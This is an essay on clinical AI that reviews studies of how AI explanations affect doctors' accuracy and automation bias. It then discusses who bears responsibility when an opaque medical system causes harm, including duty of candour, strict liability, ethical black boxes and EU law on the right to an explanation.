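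### Clinicians and a biased program

In 2023 the medical journal *JAMA* published an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues that tested almost exactly this. According to The Hospitalist, they recruited hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each clinician read nine short case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. For some patients, the clinicians also saw AI predictions, some of which the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see image-based explanations with the predictions and 231 to see no explanations.

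Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with sound AI predictions and explanations than without AI, but 11.3 points less accurate with biased predictions. Accuracy fell by 9.1 points when the biased predictions came with explanations, according to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026). The explanations therefore recovered only about two of the eleven points, and Patient Safety Learning says they failed to mitigate the harm.

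According to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations given to the clinicians showed that the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But an image-based explanation only shows which part of the image a model used, so the clinician has to work out what the model detected there and whether it should matter. The researchers in the pneumonia project had an easier task, because they had a written rule that asthma lowered the risk of death, and no patient was waiting for a decision.

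### Automation bias

People often accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Psychologists call this automation bias. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among clinicians.

The review's clearest example is a study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggestion that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A real product with this error rate would probably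 lose its users' trust quite soon, so the figures may exaggerate the danger in practice, but they show that wrong suggestions can mislead even very experienced radiologists.

Ibrahim and Hudson (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care*, argue that opacity may make automation bias worse, because doctors can't question advice whose basis they can't see. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, offers some support for this, reporting that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to check. An explanation should therefore help if it makes checking easier. If a program flags possible kidney failure and gives a high potassium level as the reason, the doctor can look up the level in a few seconds.

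Many explanations are hard to check. If a program's explanation is that a mole has an irregular border, only someone who is good at judging moles can tell whether this is true, and that person needs the program least. Everyone else learns only that there is an explanation, which may be enough to persuade them.

In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) offer an account of how this persuasion works. A language model that writes out its steps seems to be thinking, so users come to see it as something that could make a judgement for them. They defer to it only when they also believe that it knows more than they do, since they wouldn't let just any thinking person calculate a drug dose. Its advice may then replace their own weighing of the evidence, when it should only add to it. Lack and colleagues cite a study in which some participants, shown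 explanations that contradicted known medical facts, responded that "the model must know something I don't".

The paper concludes that developers and teachers should actively discourage people from asking models to give reasons for their answers. This is a strong recommendation given that the paper reports no experiment of its own, and other researchers' experiments have had more mixed results.

### What language-model explanations do to accuracy

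Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared several kinds of explanation. They asked 623 people without medical training to judge whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. An AI program gave its own answer for each photograph, and got ten right and two wrong. Some participants saw only the answer and the program's confidence in it. Others also saw a heat map of the image regions that had contributed to the answer, similar images, or a paragraph of reasons written by a language model. The table shows how much each version changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

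| What participants saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language model's reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The versions that helped people most when the AI was right also misled them most when it was wrong. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who answered wrongly when the AI was wrong had agreed with it. Compared with the bare answer, the language model's reasons increased agreement with the AI by 4.8 points when it was right and by 6.5 points when it was wrong. People agreed with the AI more often but did not get better at judging when it was right.

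The language model's reasons still produced the best overall result, because the AI was right five times out of six. If the AI is right in a proportion *a* of cases, the extra effect of the reasons on average accuracy is:

4.8a − 6.5(1 − a)

This is positive whenever *a* is above about 0.58, assuming that the two effects stay the same size. So an explanation that only makes people more obedient will raise average accuracy if the program is fairly good. Average accuracy alone therefore can't be used to tell whether an explanation helps people catch errors or just makes them more obedient. It also gives a missed melanoma the same weight as a false alarm over a harmless mole, which may cause only a week of worry.

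Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, naming skin diseases from photographs. Without AI, the doctors' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, and AI suggestions raised that by 21.5 percentage points. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that wrong advice did not mislead the clinicians, who did best when given a prediction without an explanation. But Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* says that the effect of a persuasive explanation fades sharply with clinical training, "though not completely".

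Either way, the result is weaker evidence of resilience than it seems, because doctors who are right 11.5% of the time have very little accuracy to lose to bad advice. The radiologists in the mammogram study started at about 80% accuracy and lost a great deal of it.

### Whether step-by-step reasoning exposes errors

An experiment with specialists seems at first to contradict these findings. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and scans. One group worked alone, and three groups received advice from GPT-4 in different forms. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received a diagnosis with little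 or no explanation.

In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, when both the model's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists who saw the full reasoning followed the advice in 30.4% of cases, compared with 30.6% for those who saw the short version. These figures don't support the study's conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists to recognise the model's errors. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly by making radiologists more willing to accept correct advice.

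The group that saw the reasoning also received better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when researchers told it to reason step by step and in 75% when they didn't. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the quality of the advice was the same for every group, the reasoning no longer had a statistically significant effect. They point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where AI made the biggest difference, so it doesn't prove that the reasoning was useless.

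The third form of advice, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, worked badly. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists still chose it as their diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether its justification was sound. Doctors consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early, but Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists stop looking for others.

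*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar difference between right and wrong advice. Explanations raised participants' acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which was not a significant change. The paper warns against taking these results as evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

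### Explanations that cite their sources

A citation seems a better safeguard than a paragraph of reasons, because a doctor can read the source and see whether it supports the answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), using CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before it answers. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, then saw CORA's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could revise their own answer.

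The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The results differed sharply depending on whether the doctor thought at least one source supported CORA.

| Situation | No source seemed to support CORA | A source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor adopted CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
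| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

These doctors had good reason to trust CORA when a source seemed to support its answer. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions when most of the doctors who checked its sources found support for its answer, and on 65.8% when they didn't. In the table, doctors who trusted an apparently supported answer fixed 93 mistakes and gave up 15 correct answers. But relying on that support misled them in the remaining cases, and they had no further check.

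The second row of the table describes only 48 decisions, and the researchers didn't randomly assign the supporting sources. A doctor who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more inclined to think that a source supported it. The study is therefore better evidence of where the danger lies than of how large it is.

### Studies with better results for explanations

Several studies report that explanations make clinicians more accurate, but not all of them test whether clinicians catch the AI's errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* showed participants only correct advice, so an explanation that led them to accept all of it would have produced perfect accuracy.

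Prinster and colleagues also compared two kinds of explanation for AI advice on X-rays. According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), radiologists were more accurate with explanations that pointed to features of the image in front of them than with explanations based on typical examples. They were also more receptive to the AI's advice, and were largely unaware that the explanations had influenced them. This benefit differs from the one Amann and colleagues describe, in which a doctor looks at the reasons and deliberately decides whether they are good enough.

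Sometimes showing doctors the explanation for an AI's prediction adds almost nothing to their accuracy. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the regions behind the prediction. The gain from adding the map wasn't statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias, so no single result should carry much weight.

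Changing when doctors see the advice may protect patients more than explaining it. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, both lay people and doctors who got wrong advice did worse if they saw it before making their own diagnosis than if they saw it afterward. Spitzer and colleagues mention other research in which early suggestions improved accuracy and late ones hardly helped. These findings are compatible, since people who haven't yet formed an opinion are easier to influence, for better or worse. A hospital that cares most about catching the program's errors could make doctors record their own diagnosis before seeing the advice, but it would lose some of the benefit of good advice.

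### Interpretable models and the people who approve them

Most of these experiments tested post hoc explanations: heat maps, similar images or text that a language model produced to support an answer. The results are evidence against the hope that adding such explanations will help doctors catch errors. They are much weaker evidence about interpretable models, whose explanations necessarily match how the model works.

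Faithfulness alone wouldn't protect patients, however. Lack and colleagues point out that a perfectly faithful explanation of a wrong answer doesn't guarantee that anyone will reject the answer. In Jabbour's experiment, the explanations correctly showed what the biased models were using, and clinicians still followed the models. A busy doctor with a readable pneumonia model might likewise see that asthma lowered a patient's score and accept this because the computer is usually right.

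Interpretable models help in a different way, because somebody can examine the whole model before it affects any patient. The pneumonia researchers found the asthma rule this way. Post hoc methods can help at that stage too, as with the Mount Sinai model that had learned to recognise an X-ray machine. Comparing a hundred heat maps from such a model would make the mistake obvious, even though one alone might look reasonable. Similarly, a developer who compared the biased models' explanations for many patients over 80 would have had a much better chance of noticing the bones than a clinician who saw a few vignettes.

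Developers also have time, technical training and a reason to look for faults. Amann and colleagues accept that explanations for developers can be more complex than those for doctors and patients. If explanations catch errors mainly when specialists study them in bulk, non-maleficence, the duty to avoid harm, gives hospitals a strong reason to insist on that inspection before they buy a program, but a much weaker reason to put an explanation next to every prediction.

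### An argument that explanations are never needed for safety

A 2025 review of the debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, collected the arguments in 34 publications and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. It sorted the literature into two camps, one following London and the other Floridi, and added its own arguments against requiring explanations.

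One of these, about programs that recommend treatments, resembles Robbins's dilemma. A doctor with other knowledge to go on can assess the recommendation without the program's reasons, and a doctor without such knowledge couldn't judge the reasons anyway.

This helps explain why lay people in Xu and colleagues' experiment gained so little protection from explanations they couldn't assess. But most doctors are between these extremes, like those who could see that the asthma rule was wrong without knowing everything that affects a patient's risk.

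The review's other argument is that a rule allowing only explainable models can never improve the best performance available and may reduce it, because the best explainable model can't be better than the best of all possible models. This is true, but hospitals choose from the few models that companies have built and tested, and they may not know about those models' hidden flaws. Restricting the choice to models that people can inspect could easily lead to a better choice, just as a buyer may do better by considering only used cars that a mechanic has looked at.

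### A trial that would test the safety claim

Most of the evidence comes from people who read about patients on a screen, as does most randomised research on diagnostic help from language models, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Doctors may behave differently when a real patient could die. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had help from a chatbot and those of doctors who didn't. This suggests the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot's conclusions, but the trial did not test explanations.

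A better trial could use one interpretable model that predicts which patients with pneumonia will become seriously ill. Hospitals would randomly assign doctors to one of four groups:

- no AI;
- the model's prediction alone;
- the prediction with a true account of how each feature of the patient contributed to it;
- the prediction with a fluent paragraph by a language model that knows the prediction but not how the model reached it.

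All three AI groups would receive identical predictions, which avoids the problem in Spitzer and colleagues' study. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether true explanations help. Comparing the third and fourth would show whether they help because of the information they give the doctor or just because they sound convincing. An ethics committee might well refuse to let the fourth group treat real patients. Those doctors could then work on recorded cases alongside a matching set of doctors from the other groups.

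The researchers would need to count separately how often doctors accept correct predictions and how often they reject wrong ones. They should also record deaths and emergency transfers to intensive care, with separate totals for groups such as patients with asthma.

Such a trial would have to be large, because wrong predictions are fairly rare. Suppose doctors reject 40% of wrong predictions without an explanation, and an improvement to 50% would be worth having. The researchers would need about 390 wrong predictions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual significance level. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, that means about 3,900 patients per group, and more in practice because decisions by the same doctor tend to be alike. The study by Chanda and colleagues included 48 decisions in which a doctor was right and the system was wrong.

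If doctors with true explanations rejected more wrong predictions and accepted just as many correct ones, that would be enough evidence for the argument from non-maleficence in clinical use. If they accepted more predictions of both kinds, the explanations would only be persuading them, and it would be safer for the hospital to spend its money on a more accurate model. Neither result would show whether explanations help developers, which would need a separate test with planted flaws.

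### What patients want and what they are owed

Explanations might matter to patients even if they don't make care safer. According to the 2025 review, research has shown that the public trusts accurate medical AI more than understandable medical AI. The review also reports that patients vary widely in how much detail they want about their diagnosis and care. A hospital can accommodate this by offering an explanation and letting each patient decide how much to hear.

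Preferences are a poor guide to safety, though. When the AI was right, lay people in Xu and colleagues' experiment trusted the language model's reasons more than the other explanations, and the difference was clearer when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor. A chatbot that explained itself like this would probably please many patients without protecting them any better.

Ibrahim and Hudson argue that after medical harm, a patient can also be owed something that she never asked for and that doesn't improve her health. In England, healthcare providers have a legal duty of candour to tell patients the truth about serious safety incidents and to apologise. Ibrahim and Hudson imagine a 58-year-old woman who comes to an emergency department tired, unwell and slightly confused. A triage program rates her as low risk, staff see other patients first, and she develops septic shock. It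 turns out that her beta-blockers had slowed her heart, and the program relied heavily on a fast heart rate as a sign of sepsis. But nobody can find out why it gave so little weight to her confusion, and the vendor refuses to disclose how the model works.

They think she should learn which clinical features drove the rating, what the reasoning was in medical terms, and how reliable the program is for patients like her. Good average results would not remove the duty to tell her. They also distinguish ordinary uncertainty, where doctors don't yet know why something happened, from a system whose design prevents anyone from finding out.

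The example mixes opacity with secrecy, since the vendor might be able to answer some of the questions if a court ordered it to. The staff can also already tell the patient a good deal, including the part about her beta-blockers. But even if doctors caught no more errors with explanations than without them, she could still claim that the hospital owes her an honest account of why she had to wait, and none of the experiments could refute that.

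The 2025 review would answer that medicine already accepts diagnoses without a known cause. Patients routinely consent to treatment for diseases that doctors call idiopathic, meaning they can't say why the disease occurred. This is a good reply to the idea that patients must understand every cause before they consent. It is less convincing here because the program, unlike an unexplained disease, is something the hospital chose.

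A duty of this kind would also require more accurate explanations than safety does. A rough explanation is good enough for safety if it leads doctors to make better decisions. But the woman in the emergency department wants to know what actually happened, so if a language model later wrote a plausible but false explanation, that would wrong her a second time.

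## Who is responsible when a decision cannot be explained

The woman who went into septic shock after a program rated her as low risk may want not only an honest account but also someone to take the blame, pay for her treatment and make sure other patients don't go through the same thing. If nobody can work out why the program gave her that rating, she may not know whom to ask. Károly thinks such cases will get harder as machines become more autonomous. If we can't use existing ethics to decide who is responsible for them, he has a better argument for a new ethics than the lack of an explanation alone.

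### Why learning machines might leave nobody responsible

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argues that people used to know whom to hold responsible for a machine. The operator learns from the manual what the machine will do, and by switching it on she accepts responsibility for the results as long as it behaves that way. If it does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. In the same way, someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

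Machines that keep learning after they are sold don't fit this scheme. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that constantly adjusts to the traffic in an office tower. An executive misses an important meeting because the system leaves him waiting for half an hour. The manufacturer can say that it couldn't have predicted this because the lifts changed their own settings after installation, and that some errors are unavoidable in systems that learn by trial and error.

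In premises, the argument is:

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control over the machine.
2. The people who make and operate learning machines cannot predict or control some of the things that these machines do.
3. The machines cannot be responsible either.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines cause.

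Matthias barely discusses the third line, because he is interested in the people involved. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* states it explicitly: if humans program a system, it seems that the system can't be a moral agent and so can't be blamed. Matthias concludes that society must either give up learning machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

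His argument is mainly about prediction, whereas Károly's is about explanation. A psychiatrist can predict fairly well what lithium will do without being able to explain it. Anyone can explain how a lottery machine picks the balls, but nobody can predict which ones it will pick. A hospital may also use a fixed version of a program that doesn't learn during use. It can test that version for as long as it likes beforehand, which makes the second premise much weaker.

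Károly accepts that today we could hold a robot's maker liable, or a user who operated it inappropriately. He expects this to change as AI becomes more autonomous, because the logic of the algorithm "already lives an independent life". He compares its effect on a robot with the effect of the world of numbers on a mathematician's mind. But arithmetic is also independent of engineers, and an engineer who uses the wrong formula for a bridge is still responsible if it collapses. Likewise, somebody chose the algorithm and connected it to a machine that could hurt people. Dogs live independent lives much more literally than algorithms do, and their owners can still be liable for bites.

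### A wrong dose of insulin

Suppose a hospital has a care robot for patients with diabetes. The robot measures each patient's blood sugar, calculates an insulin dose using a learned model that keeps adjusting to that patient, and gives the injection. One evening it gives a woman 16 units when her doctor would have given 6. She loses consciousness from low blood sugar and spends two days in intensive care. Investigators find that the sensor was accurate and the pump worked properly. They have a complete record of how the model calculated 16 units, but nobody can explain why her readings led to such a large dose.

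In Matthias's view, nobody is responsible for her injury, because the maker couldn't have predicted this dose, and the hospital and the doctor used the robot as the manual instructed. In a footnote, he accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without properly advertising its dangers. He calls this "a different point", though several of his critics consider it the main issue.

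### Foreseeing the kind of harm

People can be at fault for an injury they didn't specifically foresee. A lorry driver who sets off with worn brakes doesn't know whether he will hit anyone. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) mentions a similar argument that designers of discriminatory algorithms are responsible because they should have foreseen the risk during development. The maker of the insulin robot knew that too much insulin can kill and that learned models sometimes produce strange outputs. It didn't need to understand the model to set a maximum dose, or to make the robot call a nurse before giving twice the usual amount.

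Statistics can show whether it was reasonable to take the risk, although Matthias replies that they are no use here because knowing how often a machine goes wrong doesn't guarantee against errors. If trials found one dangerous dose in every 20,000, and the hospital's robots give 100 doses a day, the hospital should expect a dangerous dose about every 200 days. When one happens, the hospital can't claim it was unforeseeable, although nobody could have known which patient it would harm. Using the robots may still have been right if nurses made this mistake more often, but the hospital should have prepared for the error, for instance by checking patients' blood sugar again after each injection.

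One of Matthias's own examples supports this reply. He describes a system that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, for use in places without an experienced pathologist. Its developers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer but took much less care to prevent false alarms. Matthias concludes that the programmer isn't responsible for a false alarm, because he did his best and people knew the machine's limitations beforehand. But if they knew, someone foresaw this kind of error and decided to accept it. Matthias says that society as a whole makes that decision. In practice a health ministry or a hospital makes it, and a patient who had a needless operation could ask that institution to defend it.

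*The Start Button Problem* (2025) goes further, using the philosopher Robert Sparrow's example of a commander who activates an autonomous weapon that later kills the wrong person. The article argues that the commander had control, and so can be blamed, because he could choose whether to activate the weapon. This standard makes people blameworthy too easily. The nurse who switched on the insulin robot could also have left it off, but she had no reason to think it was dangerous. Someone who starts a machine is blameworthy only if she knew, or should have known, that the risk was too high.

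There will still be cases where everyone took proper care and no reasonable test would have revealed the problem. Matthias describes an older example, in which a NASA technician steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias treats this as an ordinary accident for which nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. He therefore needs to explain why similar accidents threaten morality when a learning machine causes them. He answers that they will become far more common as we come to depend on such machines. That is a good reason to prevent these accidents and compensate the victims, but it doesn't show that someone must be to blame for each one.

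### Duties that come with a role

*Beyond diagnostic accuracy*, an article about AI in gastroenterology, notes that traditional medical ethics assumes that an identifiable professional can explain a decision and accept responsibility for it. The article acknowledges that AI spreads responsibility among more people, but argues that medicine should keep this assumption. It says that professionals and their institutions are responsible for patients and should remain so whatever technology brings. If that is right, an algorithm can become as independent as Károly fears without taking over anyone's duties.

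*Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) holds the treating clinician generally responsible, unless the technology has a fault she couldn't have foreseen or discovered. She is to blame if she doesn't properly evaluate how well the AI performs, doesn't tell the patient about its risks and the alternatives, or uses it inappropriately. Designers have to make clear which values their system tries to maximise and how far doctors can rely on it for particular groups of patients. Clinicians and designers can meet these duties without understanding how the system reached any particular output. In the insulin case, the doctor would be at fault if the patient had poor kidney function, which makes insulin last longer in the body, and the manual said nobody had tested the robot on such patients.

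It can be unfair to put all the responsibility on the doctor. *Diffused responsibility* gives the hypothetical example of a doctor who disagrees with an AI system's recommendation but follows it because the system has always been right before. The patient has surgery instead of radiotherapy and suffers serious harm. The doctor should probably have trusted her own judgement, but a company sold her a system that gave bad advice, and her hospital may have encouraged her to rely on it.

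*Care ethics and the transformation of care* uses Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human takes the blame for a system's failure, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The article also warns of the opposite problem, that when the designer, the operator and the institution are all responsible, no one in particular may attend to the patient's needs.

Some philosophers therefore want people to take on responsibility deliberately. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* describes John Danaher's idea of "responsibilisation", in which people who face a tragic choice accept that it is up to them to resolve it and live with the consequences. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* applies a shared version of this idea to medicine. Before the first injection, the robot's maker, the hospital and the doctors could agree who will stop the robot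 after an accident, talk to the patient and investigate. The agreement wouldn't make an innocent person guilty, but it would give the patient someone to turn to. Naming one person for each task would also prevent everyone from leaving it to someone else.

### Compensation without blame

Matthias says he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility together. This makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is, because the law has long made people pay for some harms that weren't their fault. Under strict liability, an injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The usual justification is that a business profiting from a risk should also bear its costs, which it can spread among its customers through prices and insurance.

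Victims of AI can have a moral right to compensation even when nobody is culpable, though *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* reports the worry that they would have none. The insulin patient needs the same treatment whether or not an engineer was careless, and it is fairer for the maker and its customers to pay for it than for her to pay.

The patient is owed more than money, though. *Responsibility Gaps* points out that a responsibility gap can also make it hard to get an apology or an explanation. Under strict liability, the maker's insurer could pay her within a month, and everyone could then lose interest in what went wrong.

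### Whether there is a gap at all

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* presents his argument as a dilemma. If we can trace responsibility for the harm to a human, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and machines aren't suitable objects of blame, then nobody deserves blame, it is a mistake to demand that someone take it, and there is still no gap.

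This seems right about blame. If everyone involved with the insulin robot did their jobs well, the patient's family would be wrong to insist that someone must be guilty. But *Responsibility Gaps* defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility the leading theories can assign and how much people strongly feel someone should bear. To remove this mismatch, Tigard has to show that the feeling is mistaken. The feeling that someone should apologise and investigate is often right, because hospitals should do both even after an error that was nobody's fault.

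Tigard also suggests, more controversially, that certain machines might themselves bear responsibility in a limited sense. We could perhaps hold the robot responsible by trusting it less, correcting it or taking it off the ward. These responses are sensible, but people treat a faulty thermometer the same way, and the patient would still need a person to answer her questions.

Applied to the insulin case, the views give the three parties different duties.

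| View | Maker | Hospital | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a gap | Warn buyers that the robot will sometimes make errors as it learns | Follow the manual | Follow the manual |
| Foreseeing the kind of harm is enough | Test for dangerous doses and set a maximum | Estimate how often overdoses will happen and monitor patients for them | Keep patients off the robot if the risk to them is too high |
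| Roles carry duties | Help to investigate and warn other hospitals | Stop the robot, apologise and name someone to answer questions | Treat the patient and tell her what happened |
| Liability is strict | Pay, even if it was careful | Pay, if the law also covers operators | Pay only if careless, in most systems |
| There is no gap | Answer for any failing that people can trace to it | The same | The same |

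The first row is the only one under which all three parties can say that they did everything required and owe the patient nothing further. The others can be combined, so a country could make the maker pay without proof of fault, discipline a careless doctor and still require the hospital to apologise.

Matthias has since described the problem differently. According to The Irish Times (2023), he thinks closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". If he is right, in many cases somebody is responsible but has the power to avoid the consequences, and enforcing existing rules would help more than a new theory of responsibility.

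### What a hospital owes a patient when it can't explain an error

If the insulin patient were in England, the hospital would owe her the same legal duty of candour as the woman with sepsis. Ibrahim and Hudson acknowledge that this duty doesn't require certainty, so the hospital could probably satisfy the law by apologising and telling her that the robot gave her ten units too many and that nobody has found out why.

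Ibrahim and Hudson think doctors also have a moral duty to justify their decisions to patients, and that hospitals shouldn't prevent them from doing so. They propose a "presumption of ethical impermissibility" when using an uninterpretable system in high-risk care would foreseeably prevent clinicians from justifying their decisions. The most important duties therefore arise before anyone is harmed. Clinicians don't have to understand the mathematics, but before using a high-risk tool they should demand an explanation in medical terms of what it relies on and where it becomes unreliable. Hospitals should buy such a tool only if they can audit individual cases, and the law should require vendors to supply the software that an investigation needs.

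British professional guidance makes clinicians responsible for decisions they make with the help of digital systems. Ibrahim and Hudson accept this but think it is unsustainable to hold clinicians solely responsible for a system they can't question. Under their proposal, if the maker of the insulin robot refused to help the investigation, the maker would be responsible for that refusal as a failure in its own right.

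They require less explanation when the stakes are lower. A program that predicts which patients will miss appointments can be completely opaque, because its mistakes do little harm. For moderate risks, such as monitoring a chronic disease, they would accept post hoc methods like LIME. But they warn that these methods can misrepresent the model, which makes them a poor basis for candour.

Ibrahim and Hudson are also unclear about how strict they want to be with high-risk systems. They call explainability "non-negotiable" for these systems, but also say that opacity doesn't automatically make a system impermissible and that trade-offs with performance are inevitable. A presumption fits the second position better, because a hospital could try to rebut it by showing, for example, that the insulin robot prevents far more injuries than it causes. Their argument is ethical and legal, and they collected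 no evidence about how clinicians or patients see these duties.

### What a robot's data recorder can show

Winfield and Jirotka (2018) go further in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence systems*, arguing that people should always be able to find out why an autonomous system made a decision, especially one that has hurt someone or could do so. To help with this, they propose that robots carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight data recorder, which would continuously record sensor data and relevant parts of the robot's internal state. Certified standards would specify what to record, probably with a different standard for each type of robot.

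People trust airliners partly because independent investigators examine crashes in public, and Winfield and Jirotka expect investigations of robot accidents to play a similar role. Independence matters because whoever controls the recorder controls much of the evidence. In 2018 Winfield and Jack Stilgoe argued in the *Guardian* that self-driving car companies should not be allowed to investigate their own crashes, and the maker of an insulin robot would have the same conflict of interest.

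Winfield and Jirotka admit that a recorder would make it easier to find out why a robot acted but could not guarantee it. They also consider it more or less impossible to learn why a neural network made a decision by examining its internal structure, and suggest using other kinds of AI instead. Taken strictly, their demand that it always be possible to find out why a robot acted would keep neural networks out of any robot that could hurt someone. That would make it stricter than Ibrahim and Hudson's presumption, which a hospital can rebut. Researchers have since traced parts of how some networks reach their outputs, but not reliably enough to meet Winfield and Jirotka's demand.

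A recorder in the insulin robot could show whether the blood sugar reading was right, which version of the software was running, whether the pump delivered the dose the model calculated, and whether a nurse had dismissed a warning. Any of these facts might have explained the accident without anyone looking inside the model, but in this case they only rule out the simpler causes.

A good record would also let engineers run the decision again. They might find that changing the patient's recorded weight leaves the dose at 16 units, but removing one unusually high reading from the night before lowers it to 7. This would show that the old reading triggered the overdose, which a list of calculations might never reveal. For this to work, the recorder must also have saved the model exactly as it was that evening, because the robot keeps learning and the version that made the mistake may no longer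 exist by the next morning.

Even then, the engineers might not know why the model reacts so strongly to one old reading, or how many other patients are at risk. The record also can't show who should have prevented the accident. To judge whether the maker should have set a maximum dose, people need evidence from test reports and letters of complaint about what the maker knew and what competent makers normally do. If the maker's files show that it ignored reports of similar overdoses that two other hospitals sent a month earlier, it is to blame for this overdose, even if nobody ever explains the model.

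### Whether the law needed new norms

Winfield and Jirotka report that RoboLaw, an EU research project that reviewed the law on robots in 2014, found robotics too varied for a single answer. Lawmakers could adapt existing laws to cover many robots, but some uses might need new, specific rules. The EU has since written several laws that apply to opaque systems, and they differ in what they offer an injured patient.

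The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It also gives that person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years lawyers disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation of an individual decision.

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice largely settled what explanation a person is owed for an automated decision. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she wasn't creditworthy. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her personal data into that result. She had to be able to understand the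 explanation, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be sufficient. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the agency claimed that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the information to a court or regulator, which would weigh the agency's interest in secrecy against her right to an explanation.

The ruling therefore distinguishes a trace from an explanation and requires the explanation. This requirement also suits opaque models, because a company can rerun a model with different data to see how the result changes, without understanding its weights. If the insulin patient were in Austria, she could argue that the robot's dose was an automated decision that significantly affected her, and ask for this kind of explanation. Her claim would be weaker if a nurse had approved each dose, because the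 decision might then not be solely automated. However, in a 2023 case about credit scores, the court held that a score can count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Similarly, a nurse who approved every dose without thinking might not weaken the patient's claim much.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act avoids this problem, because it also covers decisions that people make on the basis of an AI system's output. An affected person can ask whoever used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of its role and the main elements of the decision. But the right covers only certain high-risk uses listed in an annex to the act. Emergency triage is on the list, so the right would help a patient like the woman with sepsis. A robot that gives insulin would normally count as high-risk because it is a medical device, and Article 86 doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only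 for that reason.

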